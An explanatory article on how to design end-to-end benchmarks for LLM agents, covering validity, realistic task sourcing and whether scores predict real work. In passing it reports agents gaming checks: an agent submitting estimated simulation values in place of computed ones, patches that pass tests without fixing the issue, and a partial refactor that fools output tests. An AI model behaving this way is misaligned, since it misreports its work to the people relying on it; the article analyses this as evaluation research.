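# Design principles for end-to-end benchmarks of LLM agents: realistic tasks, unambiguous success criteria and coverage of workflow types

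## What an end-to-end agent benchmark measures

An end-to-end benchmark for large language model (LLM) agents is a set of complete pieces of work, each with a rule for deciding whether an agent did it properly. The benchmark's developers run different agents on the same tasks and publish the share that each one completes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these results shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Whether the results are a sound basis for those decisions depends on what the tasks are and what counts as finishing one.

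### Agents and their tasks

A language model takes in and produces text, and it becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent collects an observation, retrieves what it has stored from earlier steps, and then proposes, checks and executes an action, whose result feeds into the next round. Most actions are tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to search a mailbox, run a program or change a database record. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is the harness, also called a scaffold. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* both count the model and harness together as the agent. A benchmark score therefore measures the two in combination, and the same model may well score differently in another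 harness.

For example, an agent might have to report the total of a firm's overdue supplier invoices, record that total in the ledger (the firm's book of accounts) and email the manager. This small, routine office job requires the agent to find information, compute a figure, make a lasting change to a record and send a message that somebody may act on.

To turn such a job into a benchmark task, designers must write an instruction that states what they want from the agent. They must also build an environment of files, applications, databases and services that the agent can read and change, and that starts in the same condition for every run. They choose the tools through which the agent reaches that environment, and they supply a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, to decide whether the run succeeded. The grader needs a goal state, the condition that the environment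 or the deliverable must meet for the task to count as done. For the invoices, the goal state would concern the ledger and the manager's inbox.

Careful benchmark authors write a reference solution for each task. *SkillsBench* (2026) packages each task as a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment) with the data files, a reference solution and a set of test scripts, and admits a task only after its reference solution passes every test. As Anthropic notes, this proves that the task is solvable and that the grader is set up correctly. But it checks the grader against only one solution, and the grader could still reject a different one that is equally good.

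The agent must not see the answers. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, gives the agent a virtual machine with separate folders for input files, software, output and reference material. The agent can write only to the output folder and cannot see the reference folder.

### From one run to a pass rate

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a request q, an initial state s₀, a set of tools A and an expected outcome o\*. The agent produces a trajectory τ, the full record of its actions and observations. The evaluator maps τ to a verdict y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

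An agent's final message may not match what it did. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. Many benchmarks therefore grade the final state. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note in *A Matter of TASTE* that many different trajectories can then be correct, as long as they lead to the target state. When a task has several requirements, a common rule is that all of them must be met. The benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built calculates factual completion by multiplying the results of yes-or-no checks, so one failed check reduces it to zero. Other graders give partial credit, such as those of Sun and colleagues, which return a score between 0 and 1.

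An agent's behavior varies between runs, so evaluators repeat each task. With N tasks and K attempts at each, the pass rate is the number of passes divided by N × K. Evaluators often also report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%.

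An agent's score can depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in software products, the best agent ran on the model Kimi-K3 and had an average pass rate of 73.79% over three attempts. It succeeded at least once on 87.62% of tasks and every time on 58.82%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, a 74% average would have produced about 98% and 40%. The observed figures are much closer together, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. The agent does some tasks reliably, hardly ever completes others, and had mixed results across its three attempts on 29%. The 58.82% figure matters most to someone deciding whether to let the agent handle a firm's invoices unsupervised.

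### Why test the whole job

Older tests ask for much less. A multiple-choice benchmark compares the model's answer with a label. A test of single tool calls compares one request with a reference request. The simplest category of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling, supplies one tool and requires one call; *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives the example of a function that plays a given artist for a given time. The grader, as *Notation Matters* (2026) describes it, parses the model's call into a syntax tree and matches it against the reference. No music has to play. (The leaderboard has multi-turn tasks as well, so the contrast is with this category and its neighbours, not with the leaderboard as a whole.)

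The difference lies in the dependencies between steps. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* represents a solution as a set of calls plus a set of links from one call's output to another's input. In the leaderboard's single-turn categories, the set of links is empty. An end-to-end job has many such links. The ledger entry, for instance, depends on the total, which depends on which invoices the agent found.

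In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much accuracy models lose when calls depend on earlier ones. They built synthetic chains of up to eight calls in which later calls used earlier outputs, and scored every model both with a correct history supplied at each step and with the history it had produced itself. On six-call chains, a small open model, llama-3.1-8b-instant, got 57% of calls right with the correct history and 18% with its own. By their measure, its earlier mistakes lowered its accuracy by 69% relative to the correct-history condition.

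Part of that loss comes from the scoring. Noorain and colleagues compared each call with a fixed reference sequence, and a model that had made an error could not work out the later values in that sequence. None of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct. When they credited calls that continued properly from the value the model held, the drop in accuracy after an error shrank to 15% for this model and 32% for another weak one. A stronger model, qwen3.6-27b, made no mistakes in 298 calls, so the experiment is no evidence that capable agents fail on long jobs. It does explain why correct individual calls may not produce a correct result, since an agent can carry out every later step perfectly on a wrong number and the manager still receives the wrong total.

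Xu argues that realistic tool use over many steps exposes failures that static question answering does not. These failures are harder to diagnose, however. A failed invoice run might mean bad arithmetic, a missed file or a mail tool that never worked. Kirgis and colleagues object that a single pass-or-fail result discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind the outcome, and they want evaluators to read the trajectories too.

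### The inferences behind a score

Nobody runs a benchmark to learn about a grader's output. People want to know what the agent can do, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out what has to be true before a grade can tell them. They require two equivalences:

capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive grade

Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

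Task validity and outcome validity are both "if and only if" conditions, so each can fail in two ways. Task validity fails when an agent without the capability succeeds through a shortcut, such as a stray file containing the total, or when a capable agent cannot succeed because the mail server is down. Outcome validity fails when the grader accepts an incorrect result (a false pass) or rejects a correct one (a false fail). Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. Researchers can test outcome validity fairly directly by having experts read whole trajectories and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. Vaghasiya and colleagues use this comparison to define a misjudged run. Task validity is harder to check because nobody has an independent measure of the capability.

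The left-hand equivalence is also too strict if taken literally. An agent that passes a task on two out of three attempts neither has nor lacks the capability in the definition's all-or-nothing sense. The equivalence works better as a standard for designing the task than as a description of any single run.

If both equivalences hold perfectly for the invoice task, a pass shows that the agent can do that task. The firm wants to know whether the agent can do its accounts work, including next month's invoices and the odd ones that some suppliers send. Kirgis and colleagues use the term "external validity" for this step from measured capability to usefulness in deployment. The two equivalences do not guarantee it.

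Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish three inferences from a benchmark score, each with its own conditions. Generalisation extends the result to new items of the same kind. It is safe if the test items are numerous, drawn independently from one population, and independent of the model (for example, nobody trained the model on them). Extrapolation extends the result to other benchmarks of related work, and requires performance to hold up when the problems, data and metrics change. Conceptualisation extends the result to that kind of work in general, and requires the benchmark to capture what the work essentially involves.

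Their main case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard benchmark for image recognition. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019 following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. It is uncertain whether agents behave similarly. If they do, a finding that agent A is better than agent B will hold outside the benchmark more often than a finding that agent A completes 74% of such work.

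Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the measurement theorist Michael Kane's comparison of inferences to the spans of a bridge, where the failure of one can bring down the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that inferences may each be sound and still not connect. For example, one study may show that a model answers legal questions about a text it is given, and another that lawyers produce good memos with a tool built on that model. Both can be right without the first supporting the second, because they tested different objects under different conditions.

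Reynolds also draws on Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, in which the same observations fit many descriptions that predict different results in the next case. A run of passes on invoice tasks fits "can do bookkeeping" and "can total a tidy list" equally well, and more tasks from the same template will not distinguish between them.

Benchmark builders have generally not examined validity closely. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles discussed validity and that nearly all had at least one weakness.

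### Three design principles

Ecological validity is the degree to which tasks and test conditions resemble the real work that people draw conclusions about. It supports the inference that an agent that succeeds on the benchmark will also succeed at work.

A task is minimally ambiguous when competent readers understand its success criterion in the same way. Anthropic's test is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Minimal ambiguity protects both task validity and outcome validity, because an agent that acts on a reasonable but unforeseen reading of the instruction can fail even if it is able to do the task.

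Archetype coverage means that the tasks span different workflow archetypes, which are classes of tasks that share a structure of steps, dependencies and decisions, whatever their subject matter. Like ecological validity, it helps justify drawing conclusions about real work from benchmark results, but it concerns how broadly those conclusions apply. A hundred realistic invoice tasks would still be poor evidence about work with a different structure.

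These three principles have no single canonical source. Published lists of criteria overlap with them and with one another, but no two match exactly. Sun and colleagues ask for representativeness, complexity and verifiability, while Keren and colleagues ask for validity, coverage and difficulty. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents, lists controlled probing, balanced coverage and ecological validity. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) lists structural integrity, logical determinism and ecological validity. The principles of *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research, include realism, sustained effort, clearly stated criteria and verifiability.

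Benchmarks can also use the same word for different requirements. For Keren and colleagues, "coverage" refers to the sequences of tools that tasks require. In *AgentCollabBench*, it means an even spread over subject areas, team structures and levels of difficulty. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, labels tasks by the capabilities they involve but doesn't show the agent these labels and lets it choose its own steps.

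Difficulty, under various names, is the most common criterion missing from the three principles. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, requires its tasks to be long, with the length coming from interdependent steps rather than repetition. Difficulty is worth having because it determines whether a benchmark can distinguish strong agents from weak ones. But it doesn't justify drawing any conclusion about work from a grade, and a low score is ambiguous evidence of difficulty. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of a hundred attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

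## How tasks are drawn from real work

A benchmark's ecological validity depends on the particular work it is meant to represent. Repairing a bug in accounting software is a realistic test for a programmer but not for a bookkeeper, so calling a task "realistic" means little without naming the job it should resemble.

### The term and its history

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a narrower meaning, which applies to cues and not to experiments. He studied perception, in which an organism judges some property of the world, Y, from the cues that reach its senses, X₁, X₂ and so on. A cue's ecological validity is how well it predicts the property, given by its weight b in a regression Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …, fitted over the situations that the organism actually meets. In an accounts office, for example, a supplier's reminder letter is a fairly good cue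 that an invoice is overdue, while the colour of the letterhead is useless.

Later psychologists applied the term "ecological validity" to experiments that resemble everyday life. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) object that this popular concept is ill-formed and unspecific, and that researchers who call for more ecological validity seldom explain what they mean or how to achieve it. In a commentary of the same year, *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, they add that writers have changed the meaning of Brunswik's companion term, "representative design". Brunswik used it to mean, roughly, choosing experimental situations that represent the ones to which the conclusions will apply. Benchmark builders do something close to this when they sample real jobs.

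Neuropsychologists want to predict from a clinic test how a patient will cope at home, and their definition of ecological validity still includes prediction. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, an overview of testing in schizophrenia, gives the common definition as a functional and predictive relationship between test performance and behaviour in real settings. One dimension of ecological validity is verisimilitude, the resemblance between the demands of the test and those of daily life, which is assessed by judgement without an empirical indicator.

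In AI, "ecological validity" usually means resemblance to real situations. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning used the term in the title of their 2020 paper on software that people operate in ordinary language, *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues criticise benchmarks for simplified tasks that lack ecological validity and miss the complexity of real situations. That comes close to equating realism with complexity, but much real office work is simple.

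Resemblance to real work is a suitable goal for benchmark design because designers can control it before any agent has run. They can check whether scores predict performance at work only afterwards, by comparing the two. Brunswik's question of how well a cue indicates a property then applies to the benchmark itself, with the score as the cue and the agent's later work as the property. Only experiments can settle whether closer resemblance makes the score a better cue.

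### Three neighbours

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability its designers intend it to measure. A realistic test can still lack it. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, yet Sun and colleagues found that agents used such software much less than the tasks called for and substituted scripts and the command line. A pass achieved this way is fair evidence that an agent can deliver a 3D model, but hardly any evidence that it can operate the modelling program as a designer does, even if the task came from a real designer's work. A test can also have construct validity with very little realism. The synthetic call chains of Noorain and colleagues do not resemble anyone's job, but they isolate dependence between calls.

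External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other settings and times. Even a task that exactly matches real work can lack it. Suppose the invoice task is an exact copy of one firm's files, and that firm keeps all its unpaid invoices in a separate folder. An agent that relies on the folder will fail at a firm that doesn't have one. Conversely, an abstract reasoning test might rank agents in the same order as employers would, if the same models are good at both the test and the work.

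Psychologists call realistic appearance face validity. If a task adds a company logo and an impatient manager to a ledger of six clean rows, most people would notice that the ledger is unrealistic when they open the file. The problem is harder to notice when a task convinces everyone except practitioners. Sun and colleagues give the example of turning a 2D blueprint into a 3D model. An outsider might well accept a version that uses the drawing program AutoCAD, but the researchers say architects would typically use SolidWorks or Rhino.

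### What has to resemble what

The term "realistic" becomes much less vague if designers divide a task's resemblance to real work into parts and check each one. Six parts cover most of what matters for a piece of office work.

| Part | What to check | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who wants this done, and why? | The manager has to decide how much cash to hold back |
| Starting materials | Does the agent get what the worker had, clutter included? | Scanned invoices, an outdated supplier list, last month's half-finished report |
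| Software | Do people in the trade use it? | The firm's accounting package |
| Length | How long would a practised person need? | Perhaps a morning |
| Deliverable | Would somebody use exactly this? | A ledger entry and an email |
| Acceptance | Would a professional pass it, and on what grounds? | A total that the firm's accountant would sign |

A single task can do well on some of these and badly on others. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam*, the agent must turn an orchestral recording into a printed score and a MIDI file using Dorico, a program that professionals use to engrave music. It must also submit a screenshot of the program with the score open, or it gets a mark of zero. The software is realistic, but the screenshot isn't a realistic deliverable, because it helps the grader and would be of no use to a client who wanted a transcription.

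The acceptance standard can be too lenient as well as too strict. In a manufacturing task from the same benchmark, the agent has to simulate how plastic fills a mould and report pressures, forces and times, which the grader compares with a hidden reference to within 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly but estimated some of the values instead of taking them from completed results. It scored 0.476 out of 1. An engineer who handed in guesses as simulation results would not get half credit for them. (The benchmark's pass rate, which counts only full marks, is closer to how an employer would see it.)

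A benchmark item can look realistic and still have an official label that few people agree with. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge items from nine benchmarks and found that, on average, participants agreed with the official label in 69.7% of cases. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

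### Experts' finished projects

The source of a task largely determines which of these parts will be realistic. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues asked professionals to upload past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each professional supplies a description, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way of evaluating it. AI tools on the submission site help fill gaps. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back. Engineers then build and test the task, and a committee of experts checks the reference output, the marking limits and whether the instruction contains enough information to finish the job.

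Their three conditions for admission are representativeness, complexity and verifiability. A representative task uses the workflow and software of actual professional practice, as in the blueprint case. A complex task requires a finished deliverable that would take an expert substantial time. Applying a colour filter in the video editor DaVinci is too small a task, but moving a running cheetah into a video of another race is acceptable because the tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching all depend on one another. A verifiable task has an output that a program can check, or at least an unambiguous rubric tied to something observable. "Design an RPG game with monsters" fails this condition, while rebuilding an existing game, mota.exe, in the game-making program RPGMaker XP meets it because a grader can compare the maps, characters and events with the original.

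That last pair shows that making a task verifiable can make it less realistic. People who commission games mostly want new ones, so the accepted task resembles a game designer's work less than the rejected one does. Other creative tasks in the benchmark also require matching something that already exists, such as compositing a shot of a bird to match a reference frame or animating a character to reproduce the motion in a reference video. Matching a reference is a real part of such jobs, but a benchmark that needs checkable answers will tend to fill up with work whose answer already exists.

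Using finished projects also biases the sample, because people don't upload projects that the client abandoned halfway, and confidential work must be rare too. The organisers commissioned 530 of the 1,490 task instances, presumably to fill gaps in their list of industries.

In the June 2026 results, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, came first with full marks on 24% of the public tasks and on none of the 38 hardest. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. It scored 45.9%, with a mean score of 77.4% when partial credit was included. Agents have improved a lot since June, but the task set also changed. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, compared with 147 on Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the earlier version. With the same harness and effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2%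 on the earlier set and 43.4% on the later one.

### Products that people already use

*StartupBench* (2026) draws its tasks from AI products with demonstrated adoption, so it relies on market demand rather than an expert's judgment to identify valuable work. Its developers studied what people do with these products, turned those workflows into tasks that end in a complete deliverable, and graded the results with detailed rubrics. The strongest model completed only about 30% of the tasks, although models made substantial progress on many of the others.

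Adoption is good evidence that someone wants the work done. But choosing tasks by adoption limits the benchmark to work people already give to AI, and excludes tasks for which no startup has managed to sell a product.

The 30% figure seems odd, since customers would be unlikely to stay with products that failed 70% of the time. One possible explanation is that the products surround their models with specialised software, which the benchmark's common harness lacks. Another is that customers may be willing to repair drafts that would fail under a detailed rubric. If the second explanation is right, *StartupBench* takes its requests from the market but applies an acceptance standard stricter than customers' own.

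### Work in progress

Both of these methods give the agent a job with a clear beginning. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, start in the middle. They recruited researchers, collected recordings of their sessions with AI agents together with the complete workspaces, and cut each session at a real request. A raw task at cut point c has three elements:

τ = (q, H, W)

Here q is the current request, H is the history of earlier requests, and W is the workspace just before the agent replied. Lin and colleagues rebuild W by replaying the recorded events, and they keep superseded drafts, paused runs and files with misleading names. The average task has 41 files, and in 65.3% of tasks an agent had written some of them earlier in the session.

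One of the 75 tasks is to repair a failed model-training run. Two attempts got the training running again, but only one passed all 20 checks. The other passed 16 because it had changed how the program handled coordinates, labels and losses, contrary to the requirements of a reference paper in the workspace. As a result, the run no longer trained the method the researcher was studying.

Lin and colleagues measured how much such context matters by grading the same deliveries twice. When they checked only the requested deliverables and general good practice, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each passed about 69% of tasks. When they added requirements from earlier requests and the workspace, the pass rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%, respectively. Some fall was inevitable because a pass requires meeting every check, but that does not explain why the models separated. The gap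 between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 grew from 0.44 to 11.56 percentage points, so the narrower grading missed most of the difference between them.

Recorded sessions are also a biased sample, because they come from people who already work with agents and contain only what those people thought worth delegating. Lin and colleagues also keep an episode only if it is of at least medium difficulty, its goals form a coherent whole and its outcome can be checked from the record. This excludes sessions in which users were unsure what they wanted. The files are untidy, but the agent reads a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten per task, so it never has to work out which ones have lapsed.

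### Why a record of work is not yet a task

Software repositories offer the largest supply of recorded work. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, pairs a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) with a snapshot of the project's code and a set of tests. Such material costs little, but it favours open-source projects and problems that somebody solved in a way that tests could confirm.

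But people wrote these issues for one another, as they do office email. The manager's real message about the invoices might be: "Can you do the overdue ones again, same as last month, and leave Harlow out for now?" The bookkeeper remembers last month, knows about the dispute with Harlow, and can ask the manager if anything is unclear. An agent in a fresh environment has neither this knowledge nor anyone to ask, so it has to guess unless the designer writes the missing context into the instruction. Each addition, however, leaves the agent less to do. If the instruction names the right folder, for example, the agent no longer has to search for it.

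Real work also doesn't divide naturally into separate tasks. The reply to a request brings an objection, then a revision, so the designer has to choose a cutoff and hide everything after it from the agent. Lin and colleagues check that neither the instruction nor the workspace contains information from after the cutoff, and they discard any cutoff that falls while a file is being written.

A task drawn from real work also needs a rule for deciding when it is done. A user may end a conversation with "Thanks, that's great", which doesn't give a grader a rule to apply to another attempt. Programmers write tests, but often to check the particular fix they have just made. Lin and colleagues use the researcher's later complaints to identify what the researcher had wanted all along, and keep a requirement only if a competent colleague could have inferred it at the time of the request.

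### What a score lets people claim

Readers usually want to conclude more from a benchmark than that the agent passed its tasks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that the strongest claim a score can support depends on the work activity the tasks represent, the setting in which the agent was tested, and the work product the grader examined. Benchmark reports should therefore state all three, along with what the benchmark leaves out.

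An activity here is broader than a component skill and narrower than an occupation. Summarising is too small to count, and law is too large because lawyers do many different things. Eighteen activities, including analysis, record-keeping, inspection and coordination, were derived from 12,464 task statements in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The setting matters because a benchmark does not test whether an agent can find or produce what the benchmark supplies. For example, a score earned with preselected sources is little evidence of whether the agent can find sources.

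Their third element depends on the difference between output and product. The output is the visible content, such as an answer or a paragraph, while the product is what the agent leaves for somebody else to review, file, run or continue. The product may include links to sources, assumptions and notes for the next person. In the invoice task, the output is a total, and the product is a ledger entry and an email showing the manager which invoices the agent counted and which it was unsure about. Results from a grader that checks only the total support claims only about that total.

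Hua and colleagues base their argument on studies of professions and workplaces. The same paragraph can serve as advice or as a record, and each use carries different responsibilities. How well people perform depends on the materials and tools around them. Most knowledge work goes to someone who has to use it. By this argument, a SWE-bench score supports the claim that an agent can write a patch that passes the benchmark's tests when given a specific issue and the code in a specific state. The score does not separately measure clarifying what the user needs, reviewing other people's code or planning a release.

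Results from other benchmarks support this. Codex with GPT-5.5 achieved 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only 23.3% on the 105 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that run on Linux alone, so the first score would have been a poor guide to the second. Performance also varies by activity. Lin and colleagues tested seven models, and Kimi-K3 came third on code and last on writing, so a single score for "research" would mislead somebody who wanted help writing a paper. Lin and colleagues also graded the work in two ways, which is close to a direct test of the point about products. Whether three models looked equal depended on whether the grader checked for the requested file or for a file that fitted the project.

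The argument weakens when taken further, because every score comes from particular tasks in a particular setting, and a sufficiently careful report could limit its claim to those alone. The firm with the invoices cares about next month's invoices. Hua and colleagues say that a broader claim needs additional justification, but a better description of the benchmark cannot provide it. Labelling a task "record-keeping" does not show that success will carry over to other record-keeping. Showing that requires results from other tasks or from actual work, which could in principle justify a broad claim even for a quite artificial test.

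The labels are also open to interpretation. The invoice job involves record-keeping and analysis, and arguably coordination. Hua and colleagues accept that one task can map to several activities, and ask designers to separate those that the product requires from those in the background, but two careful designers could still disagree about which are required.

Even so, the argument is a useful check on claims like that of Sun and colleagues, who write that an agent that passes their exams "demonstrates readiness to carry out sustained, economically valuable work" in the profession. A pass supports only the narrower claim that the agent can meet an expert's reference or rubric when it is given a complete brief, the right files and the software already installed. Professionals also have to respond when clients change their minds or colleagues send work back, which an agent doesn't have to do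 if it receives one instruction and works until it stops.

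## Whether realistic tasks predict performance at work

The practical argument for ecological validity is that scores on tasks that resemble a job should help an employer predict results in that job better than scores on tasks that don't. This could be false, and most of the evidence is indirect.

### What a direct test would need

The prediction is that agents' scores on a realistic benchmark track their performance at work more closely than their scores on an artificial one do. Tracking can mean ranking the agents in the right order or giving scores close to their actual success rates. If every agent succeeded half as often at work as on the benchmark, a firm could safely use the scores to choose an agent but would badly underestimate how much checking the agent's work needed.

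For the invoice task, a firm could run several agents on both benchmarks and then give each a few months of real reports, while an accountant who didn't know the scores recorded which reports needed correcting. Each model would have to run in the same harness throughout. The two benchmarks would have to be about equally hard, or difficulty might explain any difference. The firm would also need a good number of agents, since three would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

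Firms are unlikely to give real work to an agent that does badly on a benchmark, so a comparison of benchmark scores with performance at work leaves out the weak agents that would show whether low scores predict poor performance. Developers also replace models within months, which leaves little time to make the comparison. And people correct an agent's work while it is in progress, so measured performance at work reflects both the agent and the person.

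Even a full record of real work does not show what would have happened without the agent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, faced this problem when it estimated how long engineers would have taken to produce their AI-assisted output by hand. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built differently, so the estimate is only an upper bound on the time they saved.

### Measuring the work itself

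METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, has run two randomised trials to test whether AI makes programmers faster. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised METR, partly because the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

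The two results don't strictly conflict, because the benchmark measures what an agent finishes alone, while the trial timed people who knew their projects well and used their own judgment to decide when the work was good enough. An agent that succeeds half the time may still slow such a person down if finding its failures takes long enough.

The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks for that reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.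 Some developers declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have predicted to some extent where AI would help, which makes it more likely that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most.

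Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they remembered that developers in the first trial had felt faster while working more slowly.

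None of these studies measures each agent's performance at work separately, so they can't show whether a realistic benchmark predicts that performance better than an artificial one. They do show how hard it is to get even one trustworthy measurement of it.

### The same patches under a stricter standard

A cheaper approach is to keep a benchmark's tasks but have people grade the results by the standards of the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small experiment of this kind, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two projects in the first productivity trial. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without changes. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard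 documentation. The reviewers estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the average issue.

Those reviewers were not the maintainers, so METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects for a larger study. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without knowing which patches came from AI. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. To allow for this strictness, METR divided every merge rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

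Both standards were applied to the same tasks and patches, so the tasks can't explain this gap. Some rejected patches had passed the tests even though they left the issue unfixed or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard.

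METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. An agent's raw merge rate is therefore t × m, where t is the share of its patches that pass the tests and m is the share of those passing patches that maintainers accept. If m is the same for all agents, test scores overstate merge rates but still rank the agents correctly. If m varies, an agent with a higher test score may have a lower merge rate. METR's estimates of each model's time horizon suggest that m varies. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

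| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because the issues vary little in length, which makes the horizons unstable, and a difference of two minutes could easily be noise. The large drop for every model except the weakest is much better supported. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better with maintainers.

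### Requests as users type them

In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang studied how developers write to a chat-based coding assistant and rewrote formal GitHub issues in that style, without changing the underlying bugs. They estimated that the formal wording had inflated some models' measured performance by more than 50% in relative terms on public benchmarks, but by only about 10% to 16% on a private C# benchmark.

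The standard for a fix stayed the same, so the lower scores are evidence about the tasks, but it is less clear what they measure. Like real requests, the short requests give the agent less help in finding the bug. They may also omit details that the tests check, which can make a capable agent fail. The smaller effect on the private benchmark suggests that models may also have seen the public issues in training and done worse without the familiar wording.

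### A benchmark built around merging

FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, changes both the task descriptions and the grading standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. For each task, the maintainer lists faults that would stop a merge, called blockers, and lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the rubric.

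In one task the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the codebase. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the output would accept this version too. The maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

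Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on 55% more repositories than the previous version and has 43% more blocking criteria. Many concern thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These scores are not merge rates, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for quality. The share of changes that clear every blocker is probably somewhat higher than the score.

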